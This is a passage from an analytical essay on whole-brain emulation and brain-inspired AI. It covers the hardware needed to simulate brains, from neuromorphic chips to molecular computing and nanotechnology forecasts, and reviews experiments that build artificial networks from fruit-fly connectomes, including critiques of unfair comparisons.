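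Smaller models face the same obstacles. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) simulated patches of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. Each area needed its own graphics chip because a second area would not fit in the chip's memory.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics chips | 15 times slower than real time |
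| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65–119 times slower |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 supercomputer nodes | Not reported |

The two human-scale models are further from an emulation than one might assume from their neuron counts. Both take their wiring from brain scans that show connections between regions, and software fills in the individual synapses at random. Because the synapses are random, the models can avoid the memory problem by not storing them. In Feng and colleagues' model, when a neuron fires, the computer regenerates its synapses by repeating the original random draw from the same seed. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses either, according to Golosio and colleagues. An emulation would have to store every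 synapse, because a scanned brain has no seed from which to regenerate its wiring, and synapses that change with learning would no longer match the original draw.

### Stacked memory and computing inside memory

The most mature way to make computers denser is to stack chips. Manufacturers already stack thin layers of memory, connect them with vertical wires, and place the stack beside the processor. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes of stacked memory, so about 12,000 B300s could hold the 3.5 petabytes that would fill 44,000 H100s. Stacking processors on top of one another is harder, because heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones.

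Memory capacity no longer rules out emulating a human brain. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast stacked memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The whole machine has 13 petabytes, more than twice what a human emulation with long-term plasticity would need, even at full precision. The difficulty is reading data from the ordinary memory fast enough.

One solution is to put memory and processing on the same piece of silicon. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its cores. Its memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, nearly twice what the whole emulation requires at one spike per second. But this memory is bulky, and holding 3.5 petabytes would take 80,000 of these processors.

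A more radical approach is to calculate inside the memory. The chip stores each number as the electrical conductance of a tiny cell in a grid. When it applies voltages to the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. The grid thus multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers without moving the matrix. In 2023 IBM researchers described a chip with 35 million such cells that performed about 12 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly nine times as many as an H100, though at lower precision. At one cell per synapse, emulating a human brain would take almost five million of these chips. The cells are also noisy, and their conductance drifts over time. Neural networks can often tolerate that, but an emulation might not, because the drift would slowly alter its memories.

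### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips place small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which stay idle until a spike arrives. This design suits event-driven models well. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses in a box about the size of a microwave oven. In 2025, China's Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses.

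Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330. At 2.6 kilowatts each, they would draw 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of the 14 megawatts that 20,000 H100s use. Intel says a Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. If 1,330 connected machines could keep up that speed, the limit of about five times human speed would not apply. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University whose analogue circuits mimic neurons, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology but has only 512 neurons.

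These figures are for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to event-driven computing, and with five compartments each they would occupy much more of a chip. Neuromorphic hardware would make emulation much cheaper if simple neurons are good enough, but it may help very little if they aren't.

Some researchers want to use the same principles for AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI wastes energy because it runs dense calculations on synchronised chips, and that scaling alone is unlikely to fix this. They base this largely on the efficiency of brains. To succeed commercially, a sparse system would have to beat dense models that engineers have spent over a decade optimising for graphics chips.

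### How far chips are from the energy limit

Density is useful only if the hardware doesn't melt. The 20,000 H100s that might run one emulation would vaporise anything the size of a brain, so a compact machine must use far less energy per operation. Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least this much heat:

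E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

An H100 draws 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A fairer comparison counts all the bits the chip erases during one multiplication. If it erases about 1,000, the H100 uses 240,000 times the minimum for erasing them.

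On the same assumption, a computer at Landauer's limit could run the event-driven emulation, at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, on about one watt. A practical machine would need more power, because switches that use barely more than the minimum energy make frequent errors from thermal noise. Reliable switches need perhaps tens of times the minimum, and charging the wires between them takes additional energy. Even so, energy efficiency could improve several thousandfold before this limit matters.

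Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been any of three combinations. In a reversible gate, the outputs always determine the inputs, so no information is lost. Engineers can build such circuits from ordinary transistors by raising and lowering the voltages gradually and recovering most of the electrical energy afterwards. Vaire Computing, a start-up, produced a first test chip in 2025 and has talked of an eventual 4,000-fold gain in efficiency.

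The main drawback of reversible computing is its speed. Running each gate 100 times slower cuts the energy wasted per operation roughly 100-fold, but the computer then needs 100 times as many gates to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore depends on cheap, dense hardware. The program also has to store its intermediate results or run backwards to clear them. This is awkward for a brain model, because a neuron constantly loses information about its past inputs as its voltage leaks away.

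### Molecular computers and atomically precise manufacturing

The densest proposed computers would have parts built atom by atom. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler designed mechanical logic in which rods about a nanometre wide slide past one another and block or release each other's movement. He calculated that such computers could execute 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, roughly 7,000 times the H100's rate for 16-bit operations. If one instruction were equivalent to one operation, an emulation could run on 30 to 100 watts, which is 1.5 to 5 times the 20 watts a brain uses. Nobody has built such a computer, and doing so would probably require atomically precise manufacturing.

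Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, distinguishes levels of this technology. The most basic version, nanoscale machines that join small molecules into exact structures, already exists in nature, since ribosomes build proteins this way. A "complex" version would use stiff, fast machines that work in a vacuum and feed larger assembly systems. A "consequential" version would also make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery would produce a kilogram of goods every three days. Snodin gave the complex version a 50% chance of being physically possible and the consequential version 5–25%. He gave 20–70% to "advanced nanotechnology", a broader category that includes less rigid designs with similar capabilities.

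He argued that if this technology came before transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), it could bring such AI forward by making computers cheaper and more powerful. He also guessed that this effect would come before the others he worried about, such as new weapons. Wen's *Differential Nanotechnology Development* (2024) repeats the concern but relies largely on Snodin's research.

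Snodin called his probabilities "very made up". They were:

- 1–2% that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first
- about 3% that it arrives by 2040 after transformative AI
- 4–5% that it arrives by 2040 at all
- a median date of 2110, if it is possible

He was very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall. It could make dangerous weapons widely available, but it could also lead states to replace nuclear and biological weapons with less catastrophic ones. He thought trying to speed it up was probably a mistake, because faster progress would be hard to reverse and waiting would bring more information.

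Even these low probabilities may be too high. A commenter on the essay put the chance of arrival by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, arguing that no current research programme leads there. The commenter also listed physical problems, including that some of the best nanoscale bearings so far, made from carbon nanotubes, have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler assumed. Snodin replied that he found it hard to be 99.99% confident about anything of this kind, but he did not dispute that the field was off track. He estimated that it had covered perhaps a tenth of the distance in 35 years.

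Snodin's 3% has aged in an interesting way. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI then develops it in time. Many forecasters now expect AI able to do most economically valuable work well before 2040. Replacing his 16% with 80% gives:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%

Nanotechnology has become less likely to hasten AI, because so little time remains for it to come first. It is more plausible that AI will arrive first and then help to develop nanotechnology, which might make later AI cheaper.

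The 40% is the weakest number in this calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a prediction by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It replies that almost nobody has worked out how hard such technologies are to build. Epoch AI proposes specifying the technology and the abilities of the AI workers, then estimating the time and resources they would need. Until someone does this for molecular computers, there is little basis for preferring a forecast of 40% to one of 5%.

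### How cheaper computing would speed up AI

Denser hardware of any kind would help AI developers most directly by making training cheaper, but the gain would be smaller than the fall in price. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the best results by increasing a language model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The computing required grows with the product of the two, so making good use of 100 times more computing takes 10 times more data, and making good use of 10,000 times more takes 100 times more data. The largest models already train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, and the public internet doesn't contain 100 times as much useful text.

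Developers can partly get round this by using computing power to generate training data. A model can attempt millions of mathematics or programming problems, check its answers automatically, and train on the correct ones. This works less well where checking an answer takes months or requires human judgement.

Cheap computing would also let researchers run more experiments, which is how they find better algorithms. If computing takes up half the time in a research project, making it 100 times faster would shorten the project by only about half, because thinking, coding and analysis would take as long as before. The gain would be larger if AI systems did that work, and cheaper hardware could run many more of them. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research.

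Snodin also suggested in a footnote that AI built with a huge amount of computing might be more likely to rely on present training methods, and that this could, "very speculatively", affect its safety. Developers with abundant computing can train larger models and search among millions of designs without understanding why the best one works. If that approach keeps succeeding, they have less commercial reason to look for methods they understand better.

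Brute force has limits, however. The most extreme version would be to rerun evolution in a computer until it produced intelligence. In 2020 Cotra estimated that this might take about 10⁴¹ operations. The world generates roughly 3.5 × 10¹² watts of electricity, so even if Drexler's computers used all of it:

10⁴¹ ÷ (10¹⁶ × 3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 90,000 years

Some understanding would still be necessary, if only to choose a less wasteful search.

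Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about seven cents of electricity an hour, while renting one costs $2 an hour. Better efficiency alone would barely change the price, though it would let companies run more chips in a data centre with a fixed power supply. Cheaper manufacturing would lower the price much more at first, but even if chips were free, computing would be only about 30 times cheaper if they used as much power as before.

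New kinds of hardware also spread slowly. A chip factory takes years to build, and a new kind of chip needs new programming tools before most developers will use it. Snodin's consequential version of atomically precise manufacturing would remove much of the production delay, since the machinery could make more of itself, but the new chips would still need programming tools.

### Whether density favours emulation or machine-learned AI

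Emulation could gain more than language models from some kinds of denser hardware. It needs an unusually large amount of memory, so a chip with ten times the memory and no extra processing power could cut the number of chips required several-fold. Language models also benefit from more memory, but they already use a much larger share of a chip's arithmetic capacity than the 1% that CerebroSim used on LineShine.

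Much denser hardware would also let emulators include more biology and rely less on knowing what to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that their level 5, which represents the currents and voltages within each neuron, needs 10²² operations per second. H100s using their ordinary arithmetic units would draw about 100 gigawatts to supply that, the output of roughly 100 large power stations. Drexler's computers would need about one megawatt. For level 6, which adds the brain's chemistry, they would need about a gigawatt.

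In the near term, though, denser computing would help machine-learned AI much more than emulation, because AI developers can use a better chip as soon as the software supports it. Emulation researchers mainly lack biological data, which faster computers don't directly supply. More computing could help them trace neurons or fit models to recordings, but they would still have to scan tissue and run experiments on living cells.

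The effect on emulation depends heavily on when the hardware arrives. If it comes before researchers have a working model of the brain, AI companies will have years to use it first. If it comes after, researchers could quickly go from running one emulation at $40,000 an hour to running many. A hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost of an emulation to $400 an hour, about twice that of a senior professional. But machine-learned AI would get cheaper too, so emulations would still have to compete with AI systems that do similar work on far fewer chips.

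## Drawing principles of cognition from brain data for use in AI

Engineers can build brain-inspired AI without a finished emulation, but they need to learn something new from brain data. A detailed scan might help explain how the brain's circuits are arranged, how its synapses change during learning, which built-in signals guide that learning, and why the brain needs so little data and energy.

### What a scan could teach AI builders

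| What AI builders want to know | Data that would reveal it | Is a static connectome enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | Synapse maps from several animals, with excitatory and inhibitory connections marked | Often enough to suggest how a circuit works, but recordings have to confirm it |
| Learning rules | The strength of the same synapses before and after learning, and the activity and chemical signals in between | No |
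| Signals that steer learning | Maps of the brainstem and hypothalamus with cell types and neuropeptides, plus recordings from animals that are hungry, in pain or in company | It can show where the signals go, but not what triggers them |
| Efficiency | Firing rates, energy use and learning curves | It shows how sparse the wiring is, but not how often neurons fire |

The innate part of this knowledge should be fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Identifying the target of one synapse among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of all 170 trillion targets would take up about 770 terabytes, a million times more. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing circuits and for learning, rather than individual synapses, and those rules are much smaller than any scan. But a scan of an adult brain shows only what the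 rules produced, mixed with the effects of a lifetime of experience.

Fly brains are easier to interpret because learning shapes them less than it shapes human brains. Mineault gives the example of the fly's eye, where the same small circuit repeats across the visual field, much as a convolutional network applies the same filter to every part of an image. The human cortex may contain fewer layouts that researchers could recognise from the wiring alone.

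A connectome can still narrow down how learning works. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, receives dopamine from two families of neurons, one for reward and one for punishment, which mostly reach different compartments. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled this circuit with 200 different settings for properties that the connectome doesn't show. Mixing up the two families made learning worse in 88% of the settings in which the original model learned well, and never improved it. But the connectome doesn't show what dopamine does to a synapse, so Liu had to rely on earlier experiments, which found that dopamine weakens recently active synapses.

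The signals that steer learning are the brain's equivalent of a reward function, the score that many AI systems learn to maximise. Babies dislike pain and like sugar from birth because of neurons in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The cortex learns to predict the signals from these neurons and to pursue whatever triggers the rewarding ones. Human motives begin with these signals, which makes them interesting for AI alignment as well as for capabilities.

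### Which way ideas have travelled

Zador and colleagues trace all of AI's major leaps to neuroscience, in a paper that came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025. Sceptics accept that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but argue that ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. The best-known cases give both sides some support.

The artificial neuron came from biology. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if they pass a threshold. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt turned this into a machine that could learn. However, backpropagation, the method that trains almost all modern networks, came from calculus and control theory. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections accordingly. Neuroscientists still disagree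 about whether the brain does anything similar.

Convolutional networks are the clearest case of neuroscience contributing to AI. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex and found that some respond to an edge in one place, while others tolerate small shifts in its position. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, relying on such recordings rather than a wiring diagram. In 1989 Yann LeCun's team trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

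Temporal-difference learning took a longer route. It is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late, and its central quantity is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expects from its current situation, r is the reward it then receives, V(s′) is the reward it expects from its new situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the learner raises V(s). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s, building on psychologists' theories of how animals learn associations. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague later showed, in 1997, that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like δ, firing when a reward is unexpected and pausing when an expected one does not arrive.

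A version of the method that learns the whole range of possible rewards, instead of the average, also came before the brain evidence for it. Researchers at DeepMind published the algorithm in 2017, and a team that included some of them reported signs of it in the dopamine neurons of mice in 2020. Zador and colleagues nonetheless count it among the neuroscience-inspired ideas in modern AI.

AI and neuroscience arrived at similar ideas about experience replay separately. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin had a learning program store its past experiences and train on them repeatedly. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat their waking patterns during sleep. According to the theory that grew out of such findings, the hippocampus learns single events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so doesn't overwrite what it already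 knows. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 used replay, and its developers cited the biology, although the engineering version was by then over twenty years old.

The link to transformers, the networks behind large language models, is weaker. A transformer's attention mechanism computes:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each word has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of Q, K and V. The network compares a word's query with every word's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps them in a useful range. Zador and colleagues connect this to the principle that the cortex reserves its limited resources for what matters. But engineers introduced attention in 2014 to fix a problem in machine translation, where earlier networks had to compress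 a whole sentence into one list of numbers. A standard transformer also doesn't save resources, since it compares every word with every earlier word, and often with every word in the text.

Neuroscience contributed most clearly to AI's foundations, and newer methods draw on it much less. Meanwhile, many neuroscientists have started using deep networks as theories of how the brain sees, thinks and acts (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020). One reason may be that a computational principle is hard to recognise in data unless the researcher already has a candidate in mind, and AI is a good source of candidates.

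*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, gave a different reason to keep studying the brain. The space of possible designs for an intelligent system is vast and probably contains few that work, and at the time the human brain was the only proof that any did. This argument is weaker now that machine learning has found another productive region of that space. But the historical record can't show how useful large connectomes will be, because none of these ideas came from one, and the first map of an adult fly's brain was only finished in 2024.

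### How a fly keeps track of its heading

The ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass is probably the best example of a principle that researchers can see in a wiring diagram. It has about 50 compass neurons, each standing for one direction, and neuroscientists call the patch of activity that moves around them a bump. Three kinds of connection make it work:

- Nearby compass neurons excite one another through short loops, so the bump keeps itself going even when the fly is standing still in the dark.
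- Neurons called Δ7 inhibit the far side of the ring, which prevents a second bump.
- Two sets of neurons called PEN, one for left turns and one for right, connect back to the ring slightly to one side of where their input came from. When the fly turns, one set fires more and pushes the bump round.

Theorists call such a network a ring attractor. The strength of the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle between the directions they represent, w(θᵢ − θⱼ). No direction is special, so a bump that is stable in one position is stable in all of them. This is only approximately true of real rings, which have few neurons and uneven connections.

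*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* points out that theorists proposed ring attractors several decades ago to explain the cells that track head direction in mammals, but nobody could find a physical ring. The fly brain does have one. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the compass neurons connect in a consistent pattern all the way around the ring, and identifies cells that may close a gap between its ends. The connectome confirmed and refined a much older theory, so researchers already knew what to look for.

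Liu tested how much the compass depends on its exact wiring by modelling 155 of its neurons under 400 combinations of unmeasured properties, such as the overall strength of excitation and inhibition. The real wiring held a stable bump in 42% of these combinations. Shuffling the PEN connections reduced this to 10%, and shuffling the Δ7 outputs reduced it to 5%. When Liu rewired the whole circuit but kept each neuron's number of connections, it never held a bump. About half of the shuffled circuits that could still follow a turn moved the bump in the wrong direction.

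Even the wiring map of the fly's compass circuit is uncertain. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), two synapse-detection programs produced maps of the same fly that differed by 0.090 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.108 to 0.137 for maps of different flies. Researchers who draw a principle from one map of one fly should therefore check that it also appears in other maps.

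The compass is less useful to AI builders than to biologists. A computer can track a heading by storing it as one number and adding the turning speed multiplied by the time. It doesn't need the ring's way of storing an exact quantity in noisy cells. The ring might help designers of analogue chips, and it could help explain what artificial networks do, since networks trained to track a heading sometimes develop a similar ring without anyone building it in.

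### Putting real connectomes into artificial networks

A more direct way to use a connectome is to build an artificial network with the same connections and train it on a task. Researchers then compare it with a rewired version, usually one that keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

Four projects made this kind of comparison with fly wiring in 2026. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network based on the whole brain to move a virtual fly. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used a network based on the male fly's brain and nerve cord to add numbers and to match short descriptions to sequences of sensations. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà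 and Sales-Pardo, 2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to one of its brain and trained it to tell circles from stars. *What Survives on Real Drawings* (Kuklev, 2026) used Lappalainen and colleagues' motion-detecting network, without further training, to recognise hatching patterns in architectural drawings.

| Source | Measure | Fly wiring | Rewired | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Angle error on the sharpest turn (lower is better) | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° |
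| Cho and colleagues | Correct sums, up to 100 | 92.8% | 67.9% | Not tested |
| Cho and colleagues | Descriptions matched to sensations | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Circles and stars told apart | 64% | 70% | Not tested |
| Kuklev | Hatching patterns matched | 86% | 27–36 points lower | About 96% |

Jin and colleagues' result is the easiest to believe, because a fly's brain evolved to control a fly's body. Their network also learned to imitate an expert controller faster than the alternatives did. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the fly's connections had different strengths while the rewired ones were all equal. But the fly wiring still did better when the researchers removed those differences. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022), *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural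 networks*, found that a worm's movement circuit helped artificial networks learn to move but could hinder them in classifying images. The exact wiring wasn't necessary, since its general statistics also helped.

Cho and colleagues' result is more surprising, because flies don't do arithmetic. Their network had 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and training set the strength of every connection from scratch. On one version of the language task, the fly wiring scored 71%, while the best of 20 rewired networks scored 59%. This is good evidence that some property of the wiring helps, beyond the number of connections each neuron has. That property may be fairly simple. In the fly, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. A control that preserved these two-way connections would show whether the rest of the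 wiring matters.

The ordinary network in that test scored 8.7%, when guessing would score about 17%, so the training settings probably didn't suit it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that flies have a better architecture for language. Results also varied between runs, and one of the four addition runs with the fly wiring got only 79% of the sums right.

Correig-Fraga and colleagues found that networks with freely rewired connections did better than the fly's network. Randomly rewired networks still did better after the researchers removed connections until the total wiring length matched the fly's. The fly's network won only against shuffled networks that also preserved the distribution of connection lengths. The abstract puts the result more favourably, stating that the fly's network is more accurate when total wiring length is the same. The result could be an important finding about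 evolution, because a brain has to fit inside a head, but software doesn't have that constraint.

Kuklev's experiment shows why comparison with a rewired network isn't enough. Rewiring the fly circuit made it perform much worse, so the exact connections mattered. But signals taken from the model's light receptors, before they reached the circuit, gave 89% accuracy, compared with 86% for the full circuit. Small networks trained on the task did better still. In a related test of recognising walls, a readout from the whole fly brain took 46 times longer to train than an ordinary network of about the same size and was much less accurate. Simulated scanning noise in the images reduced the frozen fly circuit's accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 8 to 19 for the trained networks, but accuracy from the receptor signals alone fell even less.

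### Unfair comparisons

*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) described the first of these networks to attract attention. The network used the connectome of a fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, and only the links into and out of the connectome were trained. It classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and small colour photographs with 58%, compared with 97% and 52% for a network with a fixed random middle layer. The study had no rewired control. Enlarging the connectome improved the photograph score further, but the researchers drew the extra neurons' connections at random from the larva's overall statistics, which suggests that size mattered at least as much as exact wiring.

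The same project reported that the larval network solved 59% of chess puzzles after training on only 10,000 games, far more than transformers did after training on the same number. But the network had a large advantage unrelated to the larva, because it received each position as a graph that already contained the possible moves and marked which were legal and which were captures.

Another problem is that researchers often choose a network's settings using the real wiring and then apply them to the rewired version. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tested this on the fly's visual system. When both networks started from values trained on the fly wiring, the fly network's error after five training steps was 0.514, against 0.698 for a randomly wired network. When both started from the same random values, the difference almost disappeared. The fly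 network's apparent saving in neural activity also disappeared under a stricter control. However, Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and the stricter control rewired at most a third of the connections, so a real advantage for the fly wiring could still emerge with longer training or more thorough rewiring.

Liu demonstrated the same bias by rotating the visual network's wiring by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do the same job almost as well, because it only has to treat its input as upside down. With settings tuned for the original wiring, however, its errors were 32% larger, while those of a network with scrambled connections were only 7% larger. The test therefore ranked a nearly equivalent circuit below a damaged one, and the ranking was still wrong after 20,000 steps of retraining.

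Liu recommends tuning each network separately, and only within the range that measurements from real animals allow. This reversed one claim about the mushroom body. The real connections between two cell layers had outperformed shuffled ones by 9 percentage points, but under this rule they did worse by 9. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Brain imaging suggests about 44%, and at roughly that level the model with real wiring learned properly in only one of 120 settings. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something that the connectome doesn't show.

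### Energy use and mammalian brains

Few of these projects measured efficiency. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) used a network based on the fly's brain to steer a simulated robot around obstacles, with a laser scanner connected to the neurons that sense vibrations in the fly's bristles. The robot reached its goal in 96.6% of trials, compared with 85% and 87% for two standard image-processing networks and 89% for a randomly wired "small-world" network, in which most links are local and a few are long.

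The fly network needed 3.9 million operations per step, compared with 11.6 and 18.1 million for the image networks and 5.6 million for the small-world one. From this, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi estimate that it would use about a third to a fifth as much energy per trial as the image networks, but they didn't run it on a robot or count the energy needed to read memory. Nearly all of the difference in operations between the fly and small-world networks came from the number of connections, 3.7 million compared with 5.4 million, rather than their arrangement. The researchers trained each network only once, so some of the differences in success could be luck.

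For mammals, recordings have so far been more useful than wiring. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used data from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project scanned. They trained small networks on three decision-making tasks. Basing the initial weights on correlations between neurons' activity helped most, and placing the artificial neurons at the real neurons' positions added a small further benefit. Networks with permuted weights did about as well, so the benefit didn't depend on matching the right weights to the right positions.

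No one has a synapse-level map of a human brain, so *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) built networks from coarse maps of the connections between 83 brain regions. Each network was kept fixed, and only its output was trained. Across 200 adults, the real maps beat rewired ones, but between 28% and 75% of the advantage, depending on the control, came from which connections were strong rather than which regions were connected. A small-world network with the same size and connection strengths did at least as well as the human maps. If a simple mathematical recipe gives the same benefit, AI builders don't need a brain scan to get it.

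### Does AI still lack something that brains have?

Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, the organisation that launched E11 Bio, is one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI can draw useful principles from the brain. In 2016 he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued that the brain learns from many different objectives, which vary between areas and change as a child develops. A language model, by contrast, learns mostly from one simple objective, predicting the next word. If Marblestone is right, the brain's advantage may lie less in the layout of the cortex than in innate signals that determine what it learns and when, which a connectome of the cortex alone would miss. These signals could be complicated and still fit in the genome.

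Zador and colleagues think scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps in AI. AI handles the physical world badly, stops learning once training ends, and wastes data and energy. Their suggestions include giving AI several memory systems that learn at different speeds, adding dopamine-like signals that control when to learn, and replacing random starting weights with structures that a compact "genome" could grow.

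The claim about data is weaker than word counts alone make it look. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while the largest language models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, over 100,000 times as many. But the child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and the model learns dozens of languages and most academic subjects. AI can also learn efficiently without copying the brain. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched the typical score of human testers across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, mainly by learning to predict the game and planning ahead.

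A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it doesn't keep what it has learned. Zador and colleagues are right that a longer prompt is still a temporary store, and that retraining a model can damage its older knowledge. Of the gaps they describe, this is probably the most convincing for software, because an assistant that improved with each week of work would be much more useful. They are less convincing when they write that a model making something up has no internal signal that anything is wrong. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct.

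The energy comparison between AI and the brain depends on what one counts. Zador and colleagues put the training of a leading model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, which is about 14,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in its first 20 years. But a company trains the model once and can then run any number of copies. Divided among a billion users, the training energy is 50 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in two and a half hours. Answering users' questions takes additional energy, which the brain's methods could still reduce a great deal.

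The case that AI is missing principles of cognition is strongest in robotics. In the October 2026 draft of their paper, Zador and colleagues write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They attribute this partly to animals' bodies, whose tendons and fingertips do work that a robot's computer has to do by calculation, and partly to the way animals learn by acting. They also acknowledge that machine learning has already produced robots that can cross rough ground and drones that can race at champion level, so it isn't obvious that engineers need brain data to close the gap.

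AI succeeded in mathematics and programming in 2026 without these principles, so whatever the brain has that AI lacks isn't necessary for those successes. It could still make AI cheaper, or better at learning on the job. The best evidence would be a method taken from brain data that beats a well-tuned ordinary network on a task AI companies care about, using the same amount of data and computing. None of the connectome experiments comes close to showing this. AI systems are also increasingly able to search for better learning methods themselves, and may find the ones the brain uses, or better ones, before neuroscientists do.

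### Who funds neuroscience to build AI

The largest direct test of the idea so far was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2016 to improve machine learning by working out the algorithms of the cortex. The programme produced the cubic-millimetre mouse map and the accompanying recordings. Neuroscientists use these data widely, but no machine-learning method in common use has come from the programme.

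Other funders support longer-term work. The US National Science Foundation supported the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, based at MIT. It also supported Yu and colleagues' larval network and the workshop that led to Zador and colleagues' paper. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative funded with a $500 million gift announced in 2021, studies natural and artificial intelligence together. The Astera Institute, a foundation set up by software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, supports neuroscience and brain-inspired AI research. Numenta, a company founded by Jeff Hawkins, started the Thousand Brains Project to build AI based on his theory that the cortex consists of thousands of similar units, each of which learns its own model of the world.

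These organisations are paying for different kinds of data. A connectome programme mostly supports the study of circuit layout, where the fly experiments have found modest effects. A funder who shares Marblestone's view should spend more on studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, cell types and neuropeptides, and on recording animals as they learn.

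## Estimating how much brain scanning would speed up AI

Researchers will probably know enough to build brain-inspired AI before they know enough to emulate a brain. Funding emulation could therefore speed up brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom considered less safe than other forms of AI. This by-product argument is one of the main reasons people give for not funding emulation. It holds only if useful knowledge arrives well before a finished emulation and AI developers gain enough from it to matter, given how fast AI is already advancing without it.

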